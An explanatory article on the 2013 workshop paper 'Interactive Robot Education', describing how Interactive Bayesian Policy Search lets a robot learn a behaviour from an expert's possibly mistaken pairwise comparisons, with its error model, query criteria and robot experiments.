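# Interactive Robot Education (2013): teaching a robot through comparisons that may be mistaken

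## Learning from comparisons before 2013

*Interactive Robot Education* is a 2013 workshop paper by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag of the TAO research group at Université Paris-Sud in Orsay. It presents Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), a method for training a robot through a person's judgements of better and worse. The robot performs a behaviour, a human expert compares it with the best behaviour so far, and the robot uses the answer to decide what to show next. The researchers wanted a robot to learn a satisfactory behaviour from a few dozen comparisons, even if the expert got some of them wrong.

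They presented the work in Prague on 23 September 2013 at *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (ECML/PKDD, 2013), a workshop on learning from feedback other than numeric rewards. The workshop was part of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Sebag also gave the workshop's invited talk, *AI, ML, RL, Rewards, Energy, Values* (2013), arguing that machines should learn their objective as well as optimise it.

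### Policies, rewards and utilities

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. For example, a robot might be in a corridor of five cells, with a battery charger in the fifth. The robot's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are to move left, move right or stay. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until cell 5, then stay". One run of a policy is a *trajectory*. Starting from cell 1, this policy produces the trajectory 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5.

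In the standard setting a designer attaches a *reward*, a number, to each state. The charger might earn 1 and every other cell 0. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the robot gains by arriving early. If r(s_h) is the reward in the state at step h, the robot looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^h r(s_h) ].

IBPS and its authors' two earlier methods rely on a second way to write the same total. A vector u describes a trajectory by listing the discounted time spent in each cell. With γ = 0.9, the direct run gives u = (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 1.25), where the last entry adds the two steps at the charger. The weight vector w = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) lists the reward for each cell. The total is the inner product ⟨w, u⟩, which is 1.25 for this run. A robot that moves back and forth through cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 produces u′ =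 (1.81, 1.63, 0.66, 0.59, 0) and a total of 0.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, nobody writes down the weights w. The expert watches both runs and prefers the direct one, and in these authors' methods the robot must find weights that explain that answer. The inner product ⟨w, u⟩ is now the *utility* of the trajectory to the expert. Each comparison gives one bit of information, showing which utility is larger but not by how much.

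### Why swarm robots called for comparisons

The French group came to comparisons through swarm robotics, which tries to get reliable collective behaviour from many small, individually unreliable robots. Symbrion, a European swarm robotics project, funded Akrour's work. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag likened the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony accomplishes a task. Designers know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so they cannot write a reward for the individual robot.

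Simulation offers little relief. Its cost grows faster than the size of the swarm, and manufacturing differences between the robots make its predictions inaccurate.

Inverse reinforcement learning is one established way to avoid writing a reward. An expert demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than the policies found so far. The algorithm then computes the best policy for that reward and repeats the process. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the same 2013 workshop, point out that a demonstration amounts to an implicit preference for one solution over all others. But the method needs someone who can produce that solution. It also usually needs a model of how actions change the state, and informative features such as a vehicle's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian.

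A person can hardly steer one small robot through its part in a swarm, and does not know what that part should look like. In slides for a talk in Reykjavik the same month, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013), Sebag wrote "No demonstrations in swarm robotics". An expert may still be able to tell whether a new attempt improves on an old one.

### Learning a utility from rankings

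Preference-based Policy Learning (PPL), the 2011 method, needs only this ability. The robot first demonstrates two policies, which the expert puts in order. From then on each round has four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a new policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the policies already shown.
3. The robot fits a utility to the whole ranking.
4. The robot trains on its own, using that utility to score new policies, and picks one for the next demonstration.

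For the third step Akrour and colleagues used a ranking support vector machine (ranking-SVM), a standard tool for learning a score from ordered examples. It solves the following problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to ⟨w, uᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, uⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

with one constraint for every pair in which the expert placed trajectory i above trajectory j. The preferred trajectory should score at least 1 more than the other. Where it does not, the slack variable ξᵢⱼ makes up the shortfall, at a price that the constant C sets. Among the weight vectors that do equally well on the constraints, the first term favours the shortest.

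Constructing the vector u requires no expert knowledge either. At each time step the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands. If the record differs enough from all earlier ones, it becomes a new "sensorimotor state"; otherwise it counts towards an existing state. A trajectory is then represented as a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. States the robot discovers later have the value 0 in older histograms.

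The utility is learned on these histograms, although the weights of the robot's neural network already describe each policy completely. This is because the expert judges what the robot does, and behaviour does not vary smoothly with network weights. A tiny change in the weights may make the robot turn right at an obstacle instead of left, and send it to a different part of the room for the rest of the run. Two networks with nearly equal weights can therefore deserve very different utilities, and a few dozen rankings are not enough to learn a function that changes so abruptly. The histograms are good for judging a policy but cannot drive the motors.

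PPL therefore searches over network weights but scores policies using their histograms. In the self-training step, the robot randomly perturbs the weights of its best network, runs each variant and computes its histogram. The variant's score is the learned utility plus a bonus for visiting states that earlier demonstrations did not. The bonus counts for more after a demonstration beats all previous ones and for less after one that does not. In the maze experiment, the robot tried about 70 policies, in ten rounds of seven variants, for each one it showed the expert.

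A maze experiment tested whether PPL saves the expert work. A simulated robot with eight short-range infrared sensors had 2,000 time steps to reach a zone at the far end. Away from the walls, every place looked the same to it. A program played the expert and preferred the demonstration that came closer to the zone or reached it earlier. Over 41 runs, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the zone with PPL. It needed 140 when the expert's rankings alone guided the search, with no learned utility to filter out poor candidates. A version of PPL that learned the utility on the network's 121 weights did no better than the expert's rankings alone, which supports using histograms instead.

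The saving depends on the task. It was roughly tenfold when two robots had to explore an arena together. On a grid of sixteen cells, however, PPL found an optimal policy at about the 30th demonstration, later than novelty search, which ignores the expert's preferences and just looks for new behaviour. Novelty search found one at about the 20th. A learned utility seems to help once the space of behaviours is too large to cover by exploring. All these tests ran in a simulator, although PPL was meant to work without one.

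### Choosing what to show

Even 39 demonstrations are a lot for someone to watch from start to finish. PPL chose its demonstrations by a rule of thumb, the learned utility plus a bonus for novelty. *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning; Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced this rule with an estimate of how useful the expert's answer would be. The expert now compared each new trajectory only with the best one so far.

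PPL uses a single weight vector, although many others would fit the expert's answers equally well. APRIL takes the whole set of them into account. A candidate trajectory divides this set into the weight vectors that rank it above the current best and those that rank it below. If nearly all of them fall on one side, the robot will learn little from the expert's answer. APRIL selects a candidate whose comparison should leave the expert with a good trajectory whichever answer the expert gives. This criterion approximates the expected utility of selection, which IBPS later used. To estimate it, the robot solves the ranking problem twice for each trajectory, once under each possible answer. It uses the two solutions to represent the two parts of the set, and their objective values to estimate how probable each part is.

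APRIL was compared with inverse reinforcement learning on two standard simulated problems. In "mountain car", an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert trajectory, which according to Sebag's slides was the best of 1,000. It found an optimal policy in its second iteration on the cancer problem and after about seven on mountain car. APRIL had no such trajectory and caught up after about 15 comparisons on both problems, averaged over 101 runs. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, had not caught up on either problem by then.

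So 15 bits of feedback could replace a very good demonstration, at least on small problems. On mountain car, the comparison somewhat overstates APRIL's advantage, because a run ends when the car reaches the summit. The summit therefore never appears in the description of the trajectory, and inverse reinforcement learning could not assign it a reward. More important for what came next, a program supplied the preferences and never made a mistake. In the cancer problem, it always favoured the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. The experiment added random noise to the patient's progress, but not to the answers.

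### When the expert is wrong

In a footnote to the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues concede that the expert's preferences "are likely to be noisy". They conclude that some weight vector will still fit all the comparisons, because there are always few of them relative to the number of sensorimotor states.

That assumption is reasonable, but it only guarantees that the algorithm has a solution. With more features than comparisons, some weight vector will fit almost any set of answers, including wrong ones, so the robot can't rely on contradictions to detect a mistake.

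In the corridor example, suppose the expert looks away and mistakenly prefers the dithering run to the direct one. The difference u′ − u is (0.81, 0.73, −0.15, −0.14, −1.25), and from this one answer the ranking-SVM returns weights proportional to it. Under these weights, the first two cells are good and the charger is the worst place in the corridor. The slack variables do not prevent this, because at C = 100, the value in the APRIL experiments, fitting the wrong answer exactly gives a lower objective than violating its constraint. The true weights now lie outside the set that APRIL considers, and the robot uses the false weights to choose its next demonstration. Later answers can make the SVM use the slack only if they conflict strongly enough with the mistaken one.

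Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a companion to the workshop paper, that running APRIL on a physical robot showed they had to account for teachers' errors. Sebag named two situations in which teachers go wrong: when the demonstrations are close to each other, and when they are equally bad, as they usually are early in training.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already published a method that allowed for mistakes. They objected to PPL's long demonstrations. Their expert instead chose between two short clips that started from the same state, picking the one closer to the desired behaviour. The clips lasted ten time steps in most tasks and a few seconds in a bicycle simulator.

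In their model, the expert has a target policy in mind and judges each clip by how far it departs from what that policy would do. If the distances are d₁ and d₂, the expert prefers the first clip with probability Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The expert is equally likely to choose either clip when the distances are equal, and the answer is nearly certain when they differ greatly. A wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of the true policy without ruling it out. The robot keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it after each answer. It mainly asks about clips on which plausible policies disagree, or which are expected to change the distribution most.

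Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, and it learned the target policy in all of them. On mountain car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing questions carefully helped little on the bicycle and on acrobot, a two-link swinging robot. The expert was again a program. It answered with some randomness, but it compared clips against a known target policy exactly as the model assumes, so the tests do not show how well the method handles other kinds of errors.

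Short clips are easier to judge, but the method needs a good simulator and a supply of informative starting states. On the bicycle, for example, every clip had to start near balance, because no policy could prevent a fall from most other positions. The robot must also simulate many runs after each new answer before it can update its distribution over policies. In 2013, Akrour and colleagues kept whole trajectories and accepted that the expert might err more often in judging them.

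Wilson's group therefore allowed for a fallible expert before IBPS did, and "Interactive Robot Education" cites their use of Gaussian noise. IBPS added a way to treat errors within APRIL's setting, with a distribution over utilities instead of policies. Wilson's group fixed σ in advance, whereas the noise model in IBPS is simple enough for the robot to average over the unknown size of the expert's errors, up to a limit that the designer sets.

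## How IBPS allows for mistakes and chooses what to show

### A model of the expert's errors

In IBPS, the chance of a wrong answer depends on how much better one trajectory is than the other. If w* is the expert's true weight vector, the *margin* between trajectories u and u′ is the difference in their utilities,

z = ⟨w*, u − u′⟩,

which is positive when u is better. A second number, the *noise threshold* δ, is the margin beyond which the expert never errs. Akrour and colleagues give the expert the following probability of preferring u:

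- 1 if z ≥ δ
- 1/2 + z/(2δ) if −δ < z < δ
- 0 if z ≤ −δ

When the margin is zero, the expert chooses at random. The probability of a correct answer rises linearly with the margin, from 50% at zero to 100% at the threshold δ. If δ is 0.4, an expert facing a margin of 0.1 answers correctly 62.5% of the time. The model covers both situations in which Sebag saw teachers make mistakes, because two similar trajectories and two equally bad ones both have a small margin.

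Most earlier work used one of two smoother curves. One comes from assuming Gaussian noise, as Wilson's group did. The other, the Luce-Shepard model, sets the probability of preferring u to 1/(1 + e^(−γz)), where γ here measures the expert's reliability and is not the discount factor. For two options it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, which Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, describes as the most common choice in preference-based reinforcement learning. Both curves approach certainty without reaching it. Like the straight line, both have a parameter that someone must set or estimate, but the straight line's parameter is easy to average over.

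### Averaging over the unknown threshold

The robot does not know δ. If it assumed that the expert had one fixed threshold and tried to find it, a single mistake at a margin of 0.4 would imply a threshold above 0.4. The robot would then have to treat all the expert's other answers as equally unreliable, or else reject the weight vector under which the mistake was so large.

IBPS therefore gives each comparison its own threshold. This suits an expert who looks away once or whose idea of the task changes. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the successor to the workshop paper, adds that several people may take turns answering. However, the robot may learn more slowly from a consistent expert.

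The robot assumes that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a *noise bound* M, which the designer sets. For a margin z between 0 and M, the average has two parts. Thresholds below z make the correct answer certain, and thresholds above z give it the probability 1/2 + z/(2δ). The result is

P(z) = (1/M) [ ∫₀^z 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z) ]

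= 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

For negative margins the formula is the same with |z| inside the logarithm. At M and beyond, the probability is 1, and at −M and beyond it is 0. With M = 1/2, the values are:

| Margin | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

M is in the same units as utility, so a designer can set it by estimating how large a difference must be for the expert never to misjudge it. If the weight vector has length 1 and the entries of each trajectory vector add up to 1, two trajectories can differ in utility by at most √2, or about 1.41. Setting M to half that maximum assumes that the expert never errs when the difference is greater than M.

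### What one mistake does

Before any comparisons, the robot treats all weight vectors of length 1 as equally probable. Each answer then multiplies the probability of every w by the chance that an expert with those weights would have given that answer:

p(w | answers) ∝ P(z₁(w)) × P(z₂(w)) × … × P(z_t(w)),

where zᵢ(w) is the margin by which w favours the trajectory that the expert preferred in comparison i. This distribution is the *posterior*.

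In the corridor example, the expert mistakenly preferred the dithering run to the direct one, and the ranking-SVM returned weights that made the charger the worst place. Suppose IBPS receives the same mistaken answer, with M = 1/2 and each run scaled so that its entries add up to 1. Under the true weights, the direct run is better by 0.27, so the mistaken answer had a probability of 0.07. Under the SVM's false weights, scaled to length 1, the dithering run is better by 0.36, so the answer had a probability of 0.98. After this answer, the false weights are about 15 times as probable as the true ones.

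Suppose the expert then watches both runs again and answers correctly. This answer multiplies the probability of the true weights by 0.93 and that of the false weights by only 0.02. The true weights are now nearly three times as probable. Under either set of weights, the expert made one mistake, but that mistake is less likely under the false weights because the margin is larger.

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues also let the expert call two trajectories comparable. The robot records this as two contradictory answers, one preferring each trajectory. Their combined likelihood, P(z)(1 − P(z)), is largest when the margin z is zero, so calling the trajectories comparable favours weight vectors that give them equal utility.

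### Two limits of the error model

The true weights keep a nonzero probability after a mistake only if the mistake's margin is below M. In the corridor, the mistake had a margin of 0.27, so M = 1/4 would have given the true weights a probability of zero. No later answer could have raised it, because the posterior is a product. Similar weight vectors with a margin just under 1/4 would have kept a very small probability. Gaussian and Luce-Shepard noise never give a weight vector a probability of zero.

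A designer could avoid this by choosing a large M, but every answer would then be weaker evidence. At a margin of 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is 0.88 if M is 1/4 and only 0.67 if M is 1.

The second limit is that IBPS learns only w, and not how competent the expert is. The paper's discussion states that IBPS enables the robot to "gradually model both the expert's preferences and the expert's competence", and Sebag's slides likewise describe δ as estimated in each iteration, but the formula does not support this. It averages out each threshold separately, always over the same range from 0 to M, so nothing about one threshold carries over to the next. With M = 1/2, the robot allows a 24% chance of error at a margin of 0.1, both at the start and after fifty flawless answers. To learn how reliable the expert is, it would need a threshold that several comparisons share, or a probability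 distribution over M that it updates.

### Two ways to value a comparison

The robot also uses the posterior to choose what to show next. The *expected utility* EU(u) of a trajectory is its utility averaged over the posterior. Showing the trajectory with the highest expected utility would be cautious, but the expert's answer might add little information.

A better criterion looks ahead to what the robot could do after hearing the answer. This is the *expected posterior utility*:

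EPU(u, u′) = P(u preferred) · max_v EU(v | u preferred) + P(u′ preferred) · max_v EU(v | u′ preferred).

For each possible answer, the robot updates its posterior and finds the best trajectory v available to it. EPU is the ideal criterion if only one more comparison remains. It is also expensive, since the robot must solve two control problems to evaluate a single pair. The *expected utility of selection* avoids this by counting only the trajectory that the expert picks:

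EUS(u, u′) = P(u preferred) · EU(u | u preferred) + P(u′ preferred) · EU(u′ | u′ preferred).

If the expert makes no mistakes, this is the average, over the posterior, of the larger of ⟨w, u⟩ and ⟨w, u′⟩.

Both criteria come from research on recommender systems. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give an example with laptops, each scored for battery life and processor speed. The customer is either a traveller who cares only about battery life or a video editor who cares only about speed, with equal probability. Suppose the best laptop so far scores (0.5, 0.6), and the system can compare it with one of two others:

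| Candidate | Average utility | Traveller gets | Editor gets | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.6, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long battery life (1, 0.05) | 0.525 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The long-battery laptop has the lower average because it is nearly useless to an editor. But an editor would keep the current best, so the system loses nothing by showing the long-battery laptop. EUS is therefore higher for this risky candidate. EPU is 1 for both candidates, because either comparison reveals which type of customer is answering, and the system can then recommend the ideal laptop.

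The two criteria can therefore rank pairs differently. However, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that under very general assumptions the set with the highest EUS is also the best question to ask. If the expert makes no mistakes, the proof is short. For any pair, the best items to recommend after each of the two possible answers form a new pair. An expert free to choose between these items does at least as well as one who receives the item matching their earlier answer, so the EUS of the new pair is at least the EPU of the old one. EUS can never exceed EPU for the same pair, so the highest EUS and the highest EPU must be equal.

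Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, compared the methods' running times on a set of 506 products. An exact search took two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS. A local search based on the replacement step in the proof took 0.05 seconds.

### The cost of noise

When the expert can err, the two maxima need not coincide, and Akrour and colleagues worked out how far apart they can be under their own error model. A mistake at margin z costs the expert z in utility and happens with probability 1 − P(z). The expected loss is z(1 − P(z)). It is small for small margins, where mistakes are frequent but cheap, and small again near M, where they are costly but rare. The worst case is a margin of about 0.28M. The expert then errs 18% of the time, and the expected loss is

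L ≈ M/19.64.

For any pair, noise therefore lowers EUS by at most L. If an asterisk marks the value of the best pair, the theorem in the paper is

EUS* ≥ EPU* − L,

with noise included on both sides. A sentence earlier in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, giving EUS* ≤ EPU* − L. That would mean that EUS always falls short by at least L, whereas the theorem and its proof establish that it falls short by at most L.

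With M = 1/2, L is about 0.025. An expert comparing two trajectories that differed by this much would pick the better one about 60% of the time, so the maximum loss is close to the smallest difference the expert can notice. Viappiani and Boutilier found a similar bound for Luce-Shepard noise, 0.279/γ. In one of their examples, with five products and very noisy answers, the pair with the highest EUS and the pair with the highest EPU shared no products, but the difference in value was only 0.015, against a bound of 0.279.

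IBPS searches for the trajectory with the highest *noiseless* EUS, which treats the expert's next answer as certain to be correct. It still accounts for possible past mistakes, because it averages over a posterior that allows for them. Akrour and colleagues gave a bound for this shortcut in 2014, and the earlier results already imply one. If the robot could choose both trajectories freely, the pair with the highest noiseless EUS would have a noisy EPU within L of the best possible.

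In practice, IBPS chooses only one trajectory of each pair, because the other is always the best trajectory so far. This halves the number of demonstrations the expert has to watch and makes the search much smaller, but the bound no longer applies. The workshop paper instead cites a result that greedily choosing the item with the highest expected utility, and then its best partner, achieves at least 75% of the optimum when answers are noiseless. This is only a rough justification, because the best trajectory so far may not have the highest expected utility of all the trajectories the robot could produce. The 75% guarantee also requires that utilities are never negative, while weight vectors in IBPS can have negative entries.

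Later work gives the choice more support. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the noiseless criterion for optimising designs through human comparisons. They proved that, under Luce-Shepard noise, it stays within a constant of the best one-step choice. In simulations with moderate noise and two options per question, it outperformed the alternatives on all but one problem. Expected improvement, a popular alternative, tended to stall because it became less likely to show the current best option again. Astudillo and colleagues point out that comparing new options with the current best is a primary way to find out whether they are better. However, their method could choose both options, so the results do not show how much IBPS loses by fixing one.

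### From one demonstration to the next

IBPS begins with a random trajectory, which becomes the first "best so far". It then repeats four steps:

1. The robot searches for a policy with a high noiseless EUS against the best trajectory so far.
2. It runs this policy once in front of the expert.
3. The expert answers "better" or "worse", and a better trajectory becomes the new best.
4. The robot updates the posterior.

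When the expert stops, the robot returns the policy with the highest expected utility, since it no longer has a reason to take risks to gain information.

The search in step 1 is difficult because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and EUS is not such a sum. It contains a maximum, which depends on whether each w favours the new trajectory or the old one. For a single fixed w, however, the problem is an ordinary one, with the entries of w as the rewards. Akrour and colleagues therefore replace the search with a series of ordinary problems:

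1. Draw a weight vector w₀ at random from the posterior.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
3. Compute the average trajectory ū of this policy.
4. Find all the weight vectors that rank ū above the best trajectory so far, and average them according to the posterior. The result is the next weight vector.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when EUS no longer increases.

EUS cannot fall from one round to the next. The weight vectors that give ū the higher utility contribute that utility, and the others contribute the utility of the old best trajectory. Optimising for the average of the first group cannot lower that group's total. If a different trajectory now has the higher utility under some weight vectors, switching them to it raises EUS.

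The process can still stop at a poor solution. In the laptop example, a search that starts from the traveller's weights finds the laptop with the long battery life, which has an EUS of 0.8. Only the traveller prefers it to the current best, so the next weight vector is the traveller's again and the search ends. A search that starts from the editor's weights finds a fast laptop that scores (0.05, 1) and has an EUS of 0.75, and it stops there in the same way. IBPS therefore restarts the search from many different draws of w₀ and keeps the best result.

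A robot's behaviour also varies from run to run, even under the same policy. The search uses the average trajectory, whose EUS is never higher than the average EUS of the individual runs, so it can undervalue policies with varied behaviour. For example, a policy might produce the long-battery laptop half the time and the fast one otherwise. The average EUS of its runs is 0.775, but the average laptop, which scores (0.525, 0.525), has an EUS of only 0.56. The run the expert sees may also be less informative than the robot expected. The paper suggests recording the robot's practice runs and showing the most informative one, as Wilson's group did.

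### Representing the posterior with samples

The formula for the posterior is simple, but averaging over it means integrating over a sphere with as many dimensions as there are features. The robot approximates these integrals with a large set of sample weight vectors, drawn uniformly from the sphere. All samples start with the same importance weight. After every answer, the robot multiplies each importance weight by the probability of that answer under the sample, then rescales them to add up to 1. It then computes expected utilities and EUS as weighted averages over the samples.

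After several answers, a few samples may have nearly all the importance weight. The robot checks for this by computing the effective number of samples, 1/Σαᵢ², where αᵢ is the importance weight of sample i. Four equally weighted samples have an effective number of 4. If one has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the effective number falls to about 1.06.

When the effective number of samples drops below a set fraction of the total, the robot draws a new set by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that moves through the sphere in small random steps. At each step, the robot picks a random point near the current weight vector and rescales it to length 1. If the posterior is higher at the new point, the chain always moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new point's posterior divided by the current one's. Over many steps, the chain visits each region in proportion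 to its posterior probability. The new samples reflect all the answers so far, so they start with equal importance weights, which change only with later answers.

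## What the robot experiments found

### Approaching another robot

Akrour and colleagues first tested IBPS on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The task came from swarm robotics, where robots may need to line up precisely and dock to form a larger "organism". In the simplified version, one e-puck had to approach a stationary e-puck that had its lights on, and then stop.

The camera took four images a second, each 52 by 39 pixels. The researchers reduced every image to one of 16 states. The vertical position of the pixels lit by the other robot's lights gave its distance, in five steps, and their horizontal position gave its direction, in three. The sixteenth state meant that nothing was in sight. The robot could stay still or turn left or right for one time step, or drive forward or backward for three. A policy assigned one of these five actions to each state, so there were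 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible policies.

Each demonstration lasted 80 time steps. The expert then compared it with the best so far, triggering the robot's front sensors for "better" or its rear sensors for "worse", and put the robot back at the start. The noise bound M was 1/2, and the entries of each trajectory vector added up to 1.

The researchers also gave the robot a model of how its actions would change its state, so it could calculate the best policy for any weight vector without practising. It used 50,000 sample weight vectors and searched for each demonstration from 50 starting points, but showing trajectories to the expert still took almost all the training time.

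After five comparisons, the robot had a policy that reached the goal in all five runs of the experiment. Five answers can distinguish at most 32 alternatives, but they were enough because there were only 16 states and the robot was given a model, so the expert only had to convey which states were good.

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, the companion paper from 2013, Akrour and colleagues call the task easy because the robot can get from the start to the target without losing sight of it. They say learning it takes about six comparisons, while APRIL needs 10 to 15 on problems such as mountain car. The tasks are too different to conclude from this that IBPS learns faster.

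The learned weights of some states between the start and the goal rose over the first few comparisons and fell later. Until the robot reaches the goal, the best trajectories only get part of the way there, so the expert favours the states along the route. Later, the expert favours the goal over those states.

### A mistake at the third comparison

In one run, the expert preferred a trajectory that spent significantly less time at the goal. After this mistake, at the third comparison, "nothing in sight" had the highest weight of all 16 states, and the robot's policy got worse. The policy recovered one comparison later.

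A mistake like this may be easy to correct because its consequences are visible. A robot that assigns a high value to seeing nothing is likely to turn away from its target in the next demonstration, and an expert is very unlikely to misjudge that.

For the same reason, the recovery does not show that the robot needed a noise model. Even a robot that took every answer as correct would have had to lower the weight of "nothing in sight" once the expert rejected such a demonstration, so APRIL might have recovered too. In the workshop paper's introduction, Akrour and colleagues promise to discuss the effect of errors "with and without noise modelling", but they report no run without it.

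The timing of the mistake is also unclear. The companion paper describes a drop in average performance at the sixth comparison and attributes it to an expert's error in one run. An error at the third comparison would not explain that drop, because the robot had recovered by the fourth. Neither paper mentions a second mistake.

The two papers almost certainly describe the same five runs, so they should count as one experiment. The companion paper calls the method MAY, but the robot, states, actions and number of runs are the same, and both papers report the success after five comparisons and the mistake at the third. They differ on how the expert could answer. The workshop paper mentions only two answers, while in the companion paper the expert could also call the two trajectories comparable by triggering the side sensors. This third answer matters because an expert who can decline to choose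 has to guess less often. Neither paper reports how often the experts used it.

The experts were the authors themselves, who knew how the robot represented its surroundings and what it would do with their answers. On a poster for the 2014 successor paper, Akrour and colleagues write that all the experts, including themselves, made mistakes, but they give no error rates. In the one human mistake they describe in detail, the expert chose the clearly worse trajectory, whereas in their error model most mistakes occur between trajectories of nearly equal utility. One case is not enough to reject the model, but nothing in the robot experiment confirms it either.

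### Varying the expert's reliability

Akrour and colleagues used a simulated grid of 25 cells so that they could control how often the expert erred. The robot started in the centre and had to reach the upper right corner. It could move in four directions or stay where it was, and every attempted move had a 50% chance of leaving it in place. Each demonstration lasted 300 time steps.

A program played the expert. Its hidden weights started at 1 for the goal and halved with each step away, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner, and were then scaled to give a vector of length 1. Its mistakes followed the error model of IBPS, with a noise bound M_E. The robot assumed a noise bound M_A. Each bound was 1, 1/2 or 1/4, and M_A was never smaller than M_E. This left six combinations, each with 21 runs of up to 60 comparisons.

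If trajectories are scaled as in the e-puck experiment, the best policy on this grid has an average utility of about 0.56 and the worst about 0.01. An expert with M_E = 1/4 therefore never errs when the margin is more than about half of this range, while an expert with M_E = 1 can get any comparison wrong. Two early trajectories that both stay near the start might differ by a margin of 0.05. The expert with M_E = 1/4 would misjudge that pair 24% of the time, and the expert with M_E = 1 would misjudge it 40% of the time.

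Learning speed depended mainly on how noisy the expert was (M_E). A robot that assumed far too much noise (M_A = 1) from a reliable expert (M_E = 1/4) still learned faster than one that correctly assumed M_A = 1/2 for a less reliable expert. But Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015) add in *Learning with the human in the loop* that the order was reversed during the first comparisons, when it was better to trust a mildly unreliable expert than to distrust a more reliable one.

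With the same expert, a robot that assumed too much noise learned more slowly, as expected from the formula. The simulated expert also made more mistakes, which the researchers had not expected.

### How the robot's caution caused more mistakes

The clearest comparison is between two robots taught by the same expert, with M_E = 1/4. One robot correctly assumes M_A = 1/4, and the other assumes M_A = 1. The second robot's caution leads to more mistakes in the following way:

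1. **The robot learns less from each answer.** Suppose the expert correctly answers a comparison with a margin of 0.1. The first robot now considers the true weights 7.6 times as probable, relative to weights that give the same margin in the opposite direction. For the second robot the factor is only 2, so it needs about three such answers to learn as much.
2. **Its demonstrations improve more slowly.** The second robot still considers many conflicting weight vectors plausible. A policy chosen to suit all of them is often mediocre under the true weights.
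3. **The expert sees closer pairs.** The new trajectory and the best so far tend to have similar true utilities, so the margin is small.
4. **The expert makes more mistakes.** The chance of an error rises as the margin shrinks, even though M_E has not changed.
5. **The mistakes slow learning further.** Each wrong answer shifts the posterior towards false weights, which makes the next demonstration less useful.

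The first robot benefits from the same process in reverse. Its demonstrations soon differ clearly in quality, so the expert judges them more accurately and the robot learns even faster. With M_E and M_A both at 1/4, the expert's error rate fell faster than linearly. Akrour and colleagues call this process a "cumulative (dis)advantage phenomenon". It makes the beginning of training the most delicate stage, because the first trajectories all have low utility and are hard to tell apart.

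The program could not lose patience, so its additional mistakes came entirely from the pairs it compared. A person's mistakes might increase more. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues suggest that poor demonstrations could discourage people and make their answers less consistent, but they did not test this. The workshop paper also says that an expert who errs more will "be deemed inconsistent", but IBPS does not learn how reliable the expert is.

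The evidence for this feedback loop is narrower than the papers suggest. *Programming by Feedback* says that the expert's mistakes increase with M_A whatever the value of M_E, but the published plot of error rates covers only four of the six combinations. Only two of these, the robots compared above, have the same expert, so the plot cannot show whether a less reliable expert would also make more mistakes with a more cautious robot.

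The experiment also tested only one way of misjudging the expert, trusting the expert too little. M_A was never below M_E, so the robot never trusted the expert too much. That is the more dangerous error in IBPS, since it can permanently rule out the true weights. In her talk in Reykjavik, Sebag concluded that "a bit of care is helpful; not too much". The grid world results support her warning against too much care, but they can't show that some care helps. A designer therefore can't conclude from them that a small noise bound is best.

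Another limitation is that the simulated expert erred exactly as the robot's model assumed, apart from the size of the noise bound. Its mistakes were independent of each other and depended only on the margin. A person may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, for example by favouring trajectories that end well over those that reach the goal early. Repeated correct answers would not cancel out such a bias. The problem extends beyond IBPS. In his 2024 talk, Akrour said most benchmarks for preference-based reinforcement learning still used simulated people, and that little was known about how well these matched real ones.

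### An earlier grid world

The companion paper reports a less successful earlier test on the same kind of grid. After 60 comparisons, only 75% of 41 runs had reached the target behaviour, even though the simulated expert followed a fixed rule and made no random mistakes.

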